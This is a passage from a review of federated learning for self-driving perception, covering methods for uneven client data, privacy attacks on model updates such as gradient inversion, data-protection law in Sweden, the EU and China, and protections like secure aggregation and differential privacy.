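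*FedCKA* (Verhoog, Ünal and Caesar, 2026) uses a harder test. It divides nuScenes, a dataset of 20-second driving scenes, among five clients by place, light and weather, and trains a 3D object detector on camera and lidar data. The scores are nuScenes detection scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and direction. The paper's own method, also called FedCKA, lets each client keep some layers of the network to itself.

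| Client | Training scenes | Own data only | Federated averaging | FedCKA | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, clear day | 265 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Boston, rainy day | 125 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Singapore, day | 226 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Singapore, clear night | 71 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Singapore, rainy night | 13 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Average, weighted by test scenes | | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

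The three clients with plenty of data would have done better training alone than joining federated averaging. The two night clients benefited from joining because they had too little data to train a usable detector on their own.

The central model is a single network and has the best score in every row, so one network can handle all five conditions. Verhoog and colleagues attribute the averaged model's poor result to forcing different conditions into one shared model, but it is more likely that averaging failed to find a network that handles them all, at least within the 40 rounds they ran.

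A model can also have a good average score but perform badly for one client. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FEDEXCHANGE*, trained a person detector on four clients, each with a different public dataset. Federated averaging gave an average mAP of 30.6, but only 13.6 on the street scenes of CityPerson, which supplied about 9% of the training images. Those scenes may be harder, but the researchers' method raised the score there to 18.7, so at least some of the shortfall was avoidable.

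### A penalty for drifting

FedProx, the method of Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, adds a penalty to each client's loss that grows with the distance from the global model. In round $t$, client $k$ minimises

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w^t\rVert^2,$$

where $w^t$ is the global model it received and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\mu = 0$ this is ordinary local training.

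In the two-client example, with $\mu$ set to 8 and a starting value of 0.50, client A stops at 0.35 instead of 0.20 and client B stops at 0.56 instead of 0.80, so the average is 0.455. Over further rounds the average settles at about 0.37, much closer to the best value of 0.32. A larger $\mu$ would bring it closer still, but the model would change less in each round.

FedProx also lets slow devices send back unfinished training, whereas a common practice is to discard it. This would suit cars that have to leave the charger early.

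Li and colleagues report an average gain of 22 percentage points in accuracy on very uneven data, none of it from driving. The gains in the driving studies are smaller and less consistent:

- Cherukuri and colleagues found improvements of at most 0.7 points over federated averaging.
- In *Argos*, FedProx finished ahead of the two other averaging methods after five rounds.
- When Yuan and colleagues divided BDD100K by type of scene, such as highway or residential street, FedProx scored 26.0 and federated averaging 27.2.
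- In their person-detection test, FedProx raised the worst client's score from 13.6 to 17.6 and left the average unchanged.

Karimireddy and colleagues' SCAFFOLD method instead corrects the direction of each training step. Each car estimates how its gradients differ from the fleet's and subtracts the difference. This addresses the cause more directly, but each car must send a second set of numbers as large as the update and remember its correction between rounds, which is awkward for cars that take part only once or twice.

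### Keeping normalisation local

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard mean and spread. Suppose a layer receives values with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 40 in a car driven by day, and a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10 in a car driven at night. A pedestrian one standard deviation brighter than the mean has a value of 160 by day and 40 at night. If each car normalises with its own mean and standard deviation, both values become 1, so the next layer can treat them alike. If the server averages the two cars' settings, giving a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 25, the pedestrian's value becomes 3.4 by day and −1.4 at night.

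FedBN handles differences between clients' inputs by leaving the normalisation layers out of the average. Each client keeps its own normalisation layers, and the server averages the rest of the model. In *FedBN*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) illustrated this with two clients learning the same simple curve from inputs with different spreads. The averaged model performed poorly with averaged normalisation layers and very well with a client's own. They name highway and city driving as a case where the method should help.

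In the test by Verhoog and colleagues, FedBN raised the average only from 0.37 to 0.41. Brightness and contrast are evidently a small part of what differs between a clear day in Boston and a rainy night in Singapore. A car that has never trained also has no normalisation settings of its own, so the manufacturer would have to give it those of another car or a region.

### Keeping other layers personal

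Other methods keep more of the network local. The simplest choose the layers in advance, usually the last ones, but Verhoog and colleagues got only 0.43 that way. FedCKA lets the training decide. After each local pass, the client runs ten of its own samples through the old global model and through its newly trained copy. For every layer, it measures whether the two versions treat the same samples as similar to one another. The measure, centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 to 1. If a layer scores below 0.25, local training has substantially changed what the layer does, and the client keeps its own version. The server averages layer $l$ only over the clients that share it:

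$$\bar{w}_l = \frac{\sum_i n_i (1-M_{i,l})\, w_{i,l}}{\sum_i n_i (1-M_{i,l})},$$

where $M_{i,l}$ is 1 if client $i$ keeps the layer and 0 if it shares it. The client decides afresh in every round.

Clients kept only 3.5% of the weights personal on average, yet the score rose from 0.37 to 0.63. The personal layers were often normalisation layers and deeper layers in the middle of the network, including those that combine camera and lidar data. The last layers, which produce the detections, were mostly shared. That may explain why keeping the last layers personal helped so little.

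The gain held up over three repeated runs, but it may well be smaller in other settings. Verhoog and colleagues tested one detector on one dataset, which had only three test scenes, totalling one minute of driving, for rainy nights in Singapore. The threshold of 0.25 was also the best of the four they tried. The other three gave about 0.60, still above the best competing method's 0.56.

Personal layers leave the manufacturer with several models to validate. FedCKA produced five, and Verhoog and colleagues tested each in all five conditions. The model for clear days in Boston scored 0.65 in those conditions and 0.47 on rainy nights in Singapore. The model for rainy days in Boston scored 0.63 in rain and 0.58 in clear weather. Rain can start mid-trip, so a car would have to switch models while driving or continue with the less suitable one, and engineers would need to test the switching too.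 Personal layers would also reduce the savings on regulatory approvals that attracted NVIDIA to a single global model.

### Choosing which cars train

A server can also reduce the problem by choosing which cars train the model. *Sense4FL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) selects cars by the streets they are likely to drive through and their chance of returning an update in time. It estimates the mix of objects on each route and compares it with the mix in the whole region by adding up the differences in each object type's share.

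Suppose a region's objects are 70% cars, 20% pedestrians and 10% bicycles. A vehicle on a main road records 95%, 5% and 0%, which is a distance of 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.50 from the region's mix. A vehicle in the centre records 45%, 35% and 20%, which is also 0.50 away. Combined in equal amounts, their data match the region's mix exactly. *Sense4FL* minimises a weighted sum of the individual vehicles' distances and the distance of their combined data, because the individual distances cause drift and the combined distance biases the global model.

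Ma and colleagues simulated a fleet of about 100 vehicles, from which the server chose 10 in each round. They divided images from one district of Singapore into 36 blocks, trained YOLOv7 on them, and then fine-tuned it on images from Boston. Their selection method beat choosing vehicles at random, by best connection, or by most streets covered. They present the mAP scores only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. The distance used to select vehicles depends only on the kinds of objects in the images, so it would not distinguish a snowy street from a sunny one with the same traffic.

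A car can also choose among its own frames. *Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested this with four federated clients on Zenseact's public dataset. It scored each frame by how unusual it was relative to a reference set. Using these scores to select frames improved detection modestly over choosing the same number at random. The main benefit was more reliable coverage of unfamiliar conditions.

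### How closely these tests resemble a fleet

Splitting data randomly among clients removes the main difficulty of a real fleet, which is that cars see different roads, so the results are probably too favourable. This applies to the path predictor of Garg and colleagues and to the KITTI test of Quéméneur and Cherkaoui. It also largely applies to Cherukuri and colleagues' main comparison on KITTI and BDD100K, although they call the data non-IID. Their clients had very similar kinds of data, even though the amounts were very different. Cars made up 71% of the labelled objects for both the largest and the smallest KITTI client, and 55% for both on BDD100K.

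Dividing the data by object class, as in *Argos*, may exaggerate the differences between cars. Cars in the same city pass many of the same signs, though clients in different countries would see different ones. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui argue that natural divisions such as place or weather suit object detection better than artificial ones, because the same object can look different from one client to another. They divided nuImages by city and month, and for five of the clients they assigned whole drives instead of single images. That is probably the most realistic of these splits, since consecutive images from one car are nearly alike.

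The five clients in Verhoog and colleagues' study are a reasonable stand-in for a few data centres in different regions, but not for individual cars. A real car drives day and night, so its data would vary more in light and weather than each client's, but would come from a much narrower range of places. A fleet would also have thousands of cars with different cameras, and only a fraction of them would be available in any round. These accuracy tests used between 4 and about 100 clients.

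The biggest difference between these detection studies and a real fleet may be the labels, which came with the public datasets the studies used. Verhoog and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how errors in automatic labels would affect their result.

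## What can be learned about drivers from the updates?

When cars are the clients, the manufacturer never builds a central archive of street video and journeys, which could be stolen, sold or handed over under a court order. This benefit needs no cryptography. It does not cover recordings still stored in the cars, and it does not apply when data centres are the clients.

The server still receives an update from each participating car, and the connection alone reveals which car sent it, when, and from what network address. Federated averaging also requires the number of training images each car used, a rough measure of how much it has driven.

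The contents of an update can also reveal information about a car's trips. Batch-normalisation layers keep a running average of the values that pass through them, and the car normally returns these averages with its weights. With the usual setting, the new average after each training step is 90% of the old average plus 10% of the current batch's average. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) shows that a server can reverse this calculation. If the server sent out an average of 50 and got back 52 after one step, the batch's average was 10 × 52 − 9 × 50 = 70. In the first layers, these averages depend on how bright the images are, so they would probably show whether the car was driven by day or by night. Gradients can also reveal the labels, and researchers have inferred classes of traffic sign from shared gradient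 data.

### Reconstructing images from an update

Gradient inversion is an attempt to recover the training images themselves. The simplest case is a single unit that multiplies each pixel by a weight, sums the results and adds a number called the bias. The gradient for each weight is the pixel's value times an error signal, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. For an image with two pixels, 0.2 and 0.8, and an error signal of 0.5, the weight gradients are 0.10 and 0.40 and the bias gradient is 0.50. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the exact pixel values. If the batch also contains an image with pixels 0.6 and 0.4 and the same error signal, the division gives 0.4 and 0.6, the average of the two images.

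Camera networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights all over the image, so simple division fails. The attacker has to search for an image that would have produced the observed gradient. Valadi and colleagues use this objective:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \left[1 - \frac{\langle g(x), g^*\rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g^*\rVert}\right] + \lambda R(x).$$

$g^*$ is the gradient from the car, and $g(x)$ is the gradient that a candidate image $x$ would produce in the same model. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so the bracket is 0.04. The term $R(x)$ grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises speckled images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The attacker starts from random noise, calculates its gradient,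 changes every pixel slightly to reduce the objective, and repeats the last two steps about 10,000 times.

Reconstructing training images from an update gets harder as the number of unknown pixels grows. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on the reconstruction error in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. The bound includes a term proportional to the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of pixels per image. Going from one image of 32 by 32 pixels to 32 images of 640 by 640 multiplies that term by about 113. The proof assumes an objective with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks do not have, but in the experiments, larger batches, higher-resolution images, deeper networks and better-trained models all made reconstruction worse.

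Federated averaging also makes it harder to reconstruct a driver's data, because each car takes several training steps before it sends an update. After a single step, the server can calculate the gradient from the change in the weights. After several steps, the change reveals only the combined effect of gradients that were each computed at different weights. Guo and colleagues found that this kind of local training is itself a fair defence.

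### What happened with object detectors

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Valadi and colleagues report what they believe is the first test of gradient inversion on object detectors. Five of the seven authors work for Scaleout, which has an interest in reassuring results, though the attack code is public.

The researchers first checked that their attack could succeed at all, using updates from batches of 16 tiny images on ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. The attack recovered recognisable content from one version of the network and nothing meaningful from another that differed mainly in whether normalisation came before or after each convolution. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the originals was 0.030 with the method of earlier studies and 0.054 when the attack matched the batch averages. These scores are so low that the researchers also judged the pictures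 by eye. When the averages were estimated from other images, the score was 0.040. Keeping the normalisation layers on the car, as in FedBN, would therefore weaken the attack but not prevent it.

In the detector tests, the attacker had very favourable conditions: one everyday photograph, one training step, and the correct labels. The tests covered two convolutional detectors, YOLOv8-nano (the smallest of its family) and RetinaNet, and one transformer, DETR. With normal training updates, all three attacks produced noise or at most a faint overall colour.

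An attack might fail only because the search was poor, so the researchers also tested whether the objective could guide a search towards the true image. They blended random noise with the true image in varying proportions. Starting from these blends, they compared a small step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. If the best random step lowers the objective more, the attacker has no reason to move towards the image. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the best random step did better.

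| Detector | Random step better, training mode | Random step better, inference mode | Image recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 97% | 0% | Faintly, in inference mode only |
| RetinaNet | 88% | 68% | No |
| DETR | 91% | 91% | No |

In training mode, the normalisation layers use each batch's own mean and spread, so the gradient depends on the unknown image in a complicated way. In inference mode, they use fixed values, so the relation is simpler. Even then, the attack's objective for YOLOv8-nano differed by only about one part in ten billion between noise and the image, and the attack failed until the researchers calculated with more decimal places. An earlier study could easily have mistaken such a failure for evidence that the model was safe from the attack.

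Valadi and colleagues call inference-mode training unrealistic for YOLOv8-nano, which is true of the standard recipe. But engineers usually fine-tune RetinaNet and DETR with frozen normalisation values, and a manufacturer that did the same with a YOLO detector would be training it in the vulnerable setting. It might do so because a car with little memory has to train on small batches, whose means and spreads are erratic. The manufacturer should check whether these values are frozen before cars start training.

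The experiment used one target image per setting, so it does not rule out that some images leak. The YOLO model had random rather than trained weights, which probably made it easier to attack, given what Guo and colleagues found for classifiers. Most of the other choices also favoured the attacker. For example, the server received each client's update separately, without secure aggregation or differential privacy, which would have made the attack harder. The same paper tested five modern image classifiers. The attack recovered a partly recognisable image from only one of them, and adding a second image to the batch turned that image into noise.

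The result depends on the server being honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. It also depends on the server having no learned image prior (a model of what the clients' pictures tend to look like).

### A server that knows what streets look like

A car maker probably has access to images that resemble its clients' data and could serve as an image prior. Anyone can download street scenes from nuScenes or KITTI, and manufacturers have recordings from their own development cars. Valadi and colleagues reason that a server in a privacy-sensitive federation may lack such data, which makes more sense for hospitals than for car makers.

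*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) shows how a server could use images similar to its clients' to improve the pictures it reconstructs from their updates. The server first computes updates from the similar images and tries to reconstruct the images from those updates, which gives it pairs of rough reconstructions and originals. It then trains a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to turn the rough versions into the originals, and applies that model to reconstructions from real clients. For batches of 256 images, each 224 pixels square, a measure of perceived difference between reconstructions and originals fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Neither a large batch nor moderate resolution therefore guarantees privacy.

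The attacked network was VGG-16, an older classifier with large fully connected layers, which the underlying attack exploits, whereas YOLO detectors consist mainly of convolutions. The diffusion model also needs a rough reconstruction to refine, and attacking the detectors in training mode yielded only noise. An image generator can always generate a plausible street, but a number plate in it may be invented. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a reconstruction matches the client's data.

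Guo and colleagues rate generative attacks a minimal threat because the attacks have so many requirements. Some can only produce an image with similar content, and others work only on networks that use the sigmoid activation function. But a car maker could easily meet one requirement, a supply of similar images. No one has yet attacked driving detectors using a prior trained on street scenes, so the detectors' resistance to a server with such a prior is unproven.

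Consecutive video frames are nearly alike, so reconstructing one frame well might help an attacker reconstruct the next. In *Images in Motion?*, Rasul, Alqobaisi and colleagues (2025) reconstructed frames from three surveillance videos using only gradients, then sharpened them with image-enhancement software. But they trained a very small network, used one frame at a time, and had shrunk the frames to 32 by 32 pixels. A 640-by-640 image has 400 times as many pixels. When the network instead trained on features that another network had extracted from the video, the attack failed after 20,000 steps, although a simpler classifier did leak its features in a separate test on still images. The study shows that video offers no special protection, but its conditions were very different from those of a car's detector.

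A car could also train and send only a small added module, as Borazjani and colleagues suggest for very large models. These smaller updates aren't necessarily private. Guo and colleagues attacked image classifiers trained this way and recovered small pictures but not larger ones.

### A server that alters the model

A malicious server departs from the protocol and sends out a model designed to leak training images. One method that Guo and colleagues tested adds a layer at the front of the network, in which each unit responds only to images above a certain brightness. If one unit's cut-off is 0.40 and the next one's is 0.45, subtracting the second unit's gradients from the first's leaves the contribution of images between those values. If there is only one such image, the division from the two-pixel example recovers it exactly. With enough cut-offs, most images in a batch are the only ones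 between two neighbouring values, so larger batches offer little protection.

An extra layer is easy to notice, so other attacks keep the network's structure and change only its weights. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed one in *No More Guessing* that also lets the attacker check whether a reconstruction is correct. It works only if the network's first layer is fully connected, which is rare in perception networks, and each client sends a single gradient for all its data. On other networks, Guo and colleagues report that attacks that change only the weights can at best isolate one example's gradient. The server then has to search for the image as before.

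Guo and colleagues consider malicious servers impractical because clients can detect the changes they make. That defence works differently in cars than in a federation of independent companies, because the manufacturer normally writes the software on both the server and the car, and a driver has no means of inspecting either. But a manufacturer willing to cheat would not need to recover data from gradients, since it could instruct the car to upload its video.

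The realistic attacker is therefore someone who has broken into the training server but cannot replace the car's software. A car that accepts only networks of a fixed structure would stop the extra-layer attack, but not one that changes only the weights. In a federation of data centres, each client has its own engineers, who can compare the model they receive with the one they agreed to train.

### Was this recording used in training?

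Membership inference has the narrower goal of determining whether a given record was in the training data. It works because models tend to do better on examples they were trained on. If a detector has a loss of 0.1 on one street image and about 0.4 on similar images it was not trained on, the first image was probably in the training data.

Membership inference, which tests whether a given image was in the training data, could reveal that a car was on a certain street at a certain time. But the attacker must already have the image, or one very like it, and usually only the car that took it does. An attacker with only the global model also learns less, because any car in the fleet could have supplied the image. The server can learn more by testing one car's update. None of the studies cited here tested membership inference on a driving model, so its accuracy there is unknown.

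### Does data-protection law cover updates?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including the cost and time required. If the server can identify which car sent an update, the manufacturer can usually link the update to the car's owner and will struggle to argue that it is anonymous with respect to the driver. Whether the update is also personal data about pedestrians in the training images depends much more on whether someone could realistically reconstruct those images from it.

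The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, applied this test to trained models in December 2024. Under its *Yttrande 28/2024 om vissa dataskyddsaspekter vid behandling av personuppgifter* (2024), the Swedish text of the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or by querying it, is insignificant. An update from one car deserves at least as much scrutiny as the finished model, because the update has not yet been averaged with others.

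In 2022, Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, examined a federated learning project in which Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The trial set-up used no real patient data, but IMY concluded in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) that exchanging weights could disclose one hospital's patient data to the other. The hospitals estimated that an attack would take specialist skill, deliberate intent and a couple of weeks, and might not succeed.

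IMY relied on two attacks that a participating hospital could run on the finished global model. Neither was gradient inversion, although Valadi and colleagues present the finding as being about that. In one of them, membership inference, the attacking hospital would feed the model records of its own patients and some invented ones, train a second model to tell the two groups apart from the global model's predictions, and test further combinations of age, sex and length of stay. It would then remove its own patients from the matches, and the rest would presumably be the other hospital's patients.

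The other attack, model inversion, changes an invented patient's details until the predicted risk approaches 100%. IMY treats such a patient as probably part of the training data. That inference is weak, because an accurate model also predicts a high risk for very sick patients who were not in the training data.

IMY found that local training appeared to have a legal basis but did not settle whether the hospitals could lawfully disclose data to each other, since Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret. IMY stresses in its *English Summary* that the conclusion about disclosure need not apply to other forms of federated learning. That conclusion carries over poorly to a fleet of cars. With two hospitals, whatever remains after one subtracts its own data must come from the other, whereas in a fleet it could come from thousands of vehicles. A patient record of a few numbers is also far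 easier to guess than a photograph. NVIDIA's platform also has only two clients, but both belong to the same company.

Valadi and colleagues report that the hospital project was not extended after the review and that the Swedish position has since softened. They cite a government inquiry's report as evidence of the change, Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen's *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026). The report classes federated learning as a technique for minimising data and recommends that public bodies use such techniques more, but it only advises the government and does not overturn IMY's decision. In April 2026, IMY's message in slides from its regulatory sandbox was simply that using privacy-enhancing techniques is good (IMY (2026)).

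Both positions are compatible with the 2023 finding. The inquiry still requires a legal basis for processing personal data with these techniques, and it calls for clearer rules on when data are sufficiently de-identified. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025), a Swedish proposal for further legal testing, notes that even the encrypted partial results in secure aggregation may have to be treated as personal data.

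### Connected cars and exports from China

The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on connected vehicles, finalised in 2021, treat most vehicle data as personal, including technical data such as speed and distance travelled, because it can be linked to a driver. They recommend processing this data in the car wherever possible, which is an argument for federated learning. But they leave the filming of public places to national law, and perception models train on such footage.

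The guidelines also apply the EU's ePrivacy Directive to cars. The directive generally requires a company to get consent before reading information stored on a user's device, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Improving a future model is hard to describe as such a service. The rule covers information of any kind, so a manufacturer may need consent to collect updates even if it can show that they contain no personal data.

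China restricts data exports more directly. Its provisions on automotive data security, in force since October 2021, define "important data" to include video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates, and personal information about more than 100,000 people. Companies must store such data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending any of it abroad.

The definition does not mention model weights. A manufacturer can argue that weights are not video, but this argument depends on nobody being able to reconstruct the video from the weights. The detector experiments support it for normal training, though they tested only one image per setting. A company that moved its server to China to avoid this problem would face a similar one in Europe, because the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, and updates from European cars may well count as personal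 data.

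## Which extra protections exist, and what do they cost?

The server needs only the total of the cars' updates to run federated averaging. Secure aggregation lets it compute that total without seeing any single update. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one participant from the total or from the model trained with it. Both have drawbacks, and secure aggregation also makes it harder to catch a car that sends a harmful update.

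### Secure aggregation

Suppose three cars hold the values 5, 7 and 9 for one weight. Each pair of cars agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One car in the pair adds the mask to its value, and the other subtracts it. Cars 1 and 2 agree on 10, cars 1 and 3 on 6, and cars 2 and 3 on 1.

| | Value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 5 | +10, +6 | 21 |
| Car 2 | 7 | −10, +1 | −2 |
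| Car 3 | 9 | −6, −1 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the right total without learning any car's value. Car 1's message equals the total only by coincidence. Real systems draw the masks from a huge range and let the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so a masked value could correspond to any original value. Each pair of cars agrees only on a short random seed, which both use to generate a mask for every weight.

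The cars can also hide how many images they each trained on, a number the server needs for federated averaging. Each car multiplies its weights by its image count before masking them, and sends the count as another masked value. In the first example of federated averaging, the server would receive totals of 450 and 1,000 and divide the first by the second to get 0.45.

### When a car loses its connection

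If car 3 disconnects before sending its masked value of 2, the server's total is 21 − 2 = 19, but the true values from cars 1 and 2 add up to only 12. The extra 7 comes from the masks they share with car 3, which no longer cancel.

The cars prepare for this with secret sharing. To share the number 4 among three cars so that any two can recover it, a car picks a random line that starts at 4, such as $y = 4 + 3x$, and hands out its heights at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 13. Any two points determine the line, but a single point fits every possible secret. Each car shares the key that generates its masks in this way before the cars send their values. When car 3 disappears, cars 1 and 2 give the server their shares of its key. The server uses them to work out the masks, 6 and 1, and subtracts both from 19 to get 12.

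But car 3's message may just be late. If its masked value, 2, arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server can add 7 and read the car's actual value, 9. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes the usual remedy, in which each car also adds a private mask and shares that as well. The other cars then help remove either the private mask of a car that reported or the pairwise masks of one that dropped out, but never both for the same car. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that this relies on the server being honest and consistent about which cars dropped out.

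Google's original protocol needs five exchanges of messages per training round, and the cars abandon the round if too few of them remain. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the protocol's running time also climbs quickly as more participants drop out. It therefore suits parked cars much better than moving ones.

The total can still reveal a car's value. If cars 1 and 2 tell the server their values, it can subtract them from 21 to get the remaining car's. A server may also learn about individual cars by comparing totals from many rounds with different participants. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cites earlier research for this risk. The method doesn't help on NVIDIA's current platform, where one client passes its whole model to the next and there is no total.

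### Three servers instead of one

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (Yuca, Internò and colleagues, October 2026) measures what a server can learn from cars and the drawbacks of preventing this. The team, from the University of Passau, Bielefeld University and Honda Research Institute Europe, studied FedLEx, a training method for non-IID data. Each client first trains alone for a while and sends the server the square of how far each weight moved. The server averages these squares and uses them to set how much each weight may change in later rounds. On the most uneven data, FedLEx was 18.7 points more accurate than federated averaging for German traffic signs and 28.8 points more accurate for Belgian ones.

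The squares also reveal what a client has seen. The researchers simulated 120 clients, each with 300 images of one to four classes of sign, and trained a classifier to guess a client's most common class from its squares. The classifier was right 50 to 84% of the time, depending on the mix of signs, against about 2% for random guessing. Knowing the most common class could reveal where a car drives, because signs for schools or animal crossings are found in particular kinds of places.

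The attack worked best on clients that had few kinds of sign. A real car passes far more than four kinds, so the attack would probably do worse on the road. But the classifier learned from only 96 clients at a time, roughly two for each class, and a manufacturer could simulate thousands. Ordinary federated averaging probably has the same leak, although Yuca and colleagues treat it as a weakness of FedLEx. An ordinary update contains the changes themselves, and the server can square them.

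The proposed remedy, PPFLex, replaces the server with three servers run by independent organisations, such as the manufacturer, a supplier and an outside provider. Each car splits every number into three random parts that add up to it and sends one part to each server. A car with the value 5 might send 12, −9 and 2. If the car with 7 sends −4, 6 and 5, and the car with 9 sends 3, 8 and −2, the servers' totals are 11, 5 and 5, which add up to 21, the sum of the three cars' values. This is a simple form of multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. The attack fails because no server sees a client's squares. Accuracy stayed close to that of unprotected FedLEx.

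The time and traffic needed to combine updates depend on how trustworthy the servers are assumed to be. The table gives both for combining two clients' updates to a small neural network with 1.68 million weights.

| What the servers might do | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One server is curious | 20.5 s | 27 MB |
| Two servers are curious and collude | 25.5 s | 54 MB |
| One server cheats | 25 min | 399 MB |
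| Two servers cheat and collude | 1 h 44 min | 286 GB |

Most of the increase between the second and third rows comes from how the cars submit their numbers. In the two faster versions, the cars split the numbers into parts themselves. The other two use a slower procedure in which the servers first prepare random masks for the cars, and even the fastest protocol took 19 minutes this way. The servers can do part of the work before any car reports.

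With ten clients, the time rose to 76 seconds for one curious server and 97 minutes for one cheating server. The smallest YOLO detector in the study by Cherukuri and colleagues has 34 times as many weights. If the time grows in proportion, ten cars with that detector would need about 43 minutes per round with one curious server and more than two days with one cheating server. The three servers also shared a fast local network, which servers run by three separate companies would not.

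PPFLex assumes that all cars are honest, and Yuca and colleagues leave harmful updates to future work. In their training runs, only two of the 20 clients took part in each round. A car that knows the old and new global models could then work out the other car's update by subtracting its own, so a real fleet would need many more participants in each round.

### Differential privacy

Hiding the individual updates does not limit what the finished model reveals. Differential privacy does, by bounding how much one participant can change the probability of any result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two fleets' data that differ in one participant, and let $M$ be the training procedure, including its random noise. For every set $S$ of possible results,

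$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a particular car's participation can make any result at most about 11% more likely. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and with $\varepsilon = 4$, up to 55 times. The US standards institute NIST considers a budget of 1 or less strong privacy, according to guidance cited in *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025).

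Training meets the bound in two steps. The first is clipping, which shortens any update $u$ that is longer than a limit $C$:

$$u' = u\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u\rVert}\right).$$

The update (3, 4) has length 5, so a limit of $C = 1$ scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The second step adds random noise in proportion to $C$, enough to mask the largest contribution one car can make.

If the cars trust the server, it can add the noise once, to the total. With 100 cars and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average then has noise of 0.01 per weight. If each car has to add that much noise itself, the average has noise of 0.1. Secure aggregation removes most of this extra noise. Because the server sees only the total, each car can add a tenth of the noise, which brings the average back to 0.01.

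Accuracy tends to fall most on rare objects. If one car in the hundred met a kangaroo, its clipped update can move a weight in the average by at most 0.01, about as much as the noise. If fifty cars met one, their updates could move it by up to 0.5. Clipping also shortens large gradients the most, and a model usually produces those for objects it handles badly. This loss is hard to avoid, because the privacy guarantee is meant to stop the model from depending on what a single car saw. Some evidence from medicine suggests that noise harms classes unequally. In *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, a strict privacy budget hurt the recognition of people without hypertension more than of people with it, though that does not show that the rarer class is always harmed more.

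In *SecureDrive-FL*, Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026) used over 50,000 images from driver-facing cameras to test a network that sorts them into ten classes, such as safe driving, texting and drinking. Protecting the network with clipping and noise reduced its accuracy from 93.8% to 80.0%, more than tripling its errors, and made training take 23 times as long.

Gül and colleagues used a privacy budget of 4 per round, which adds up over 120 rounds to 480 by simple addition, or about 48.9 by their tighter accounting. A total of 48.9 allows one image to change the probability of a training result by a factor of around $10^{21}$. That guarantees almost nothing, although a real attacker may learn much less than the bound allows. The researchers also clipped the gradients of individual images instead of a car's whole update. This protects a single image, but a car films the same street in hundreds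 of similar frames, so hiding a journey would take more noise.

Other driving studies report smaller losses. Alshammari, Abubakar and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning-based Semantic Segmentation for Lane and Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to label every pixel of images from a driving simulator, and report that it kept over 90% of its accuracy when they added noise to the updates. Their overview of the method mentions only the noise, which guarantees little privacy without a limit on the size of each contribution. *RoadFed* (2025), on detecting road dangers, reports accuracy below 90% for privacy budgets under 0.2, and 12.43% higher accuracy at 0.8 than at 0.001. At 0.001, noise added in the car should drown out nearly everything the car has learned, so a drop this small suggests that the budget covers only part of the information used in training. The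 80.0% in *SecureDrive-FL* deserves more weight because the paper states its clipping limit, noise level and total budget.

More training does not remove the loss of accuracy. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) derives an upper bound on the remaining gap that grows with the square of both the noise level and the clipping limit $C$. The proof assumes a simple bowl-shaped loss and a fixed step size, but it shows why $C$ is hard to choose, since a high limit brings more noise and a low one removes more of what unusual cars have learned.

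### Homomorphic encryption

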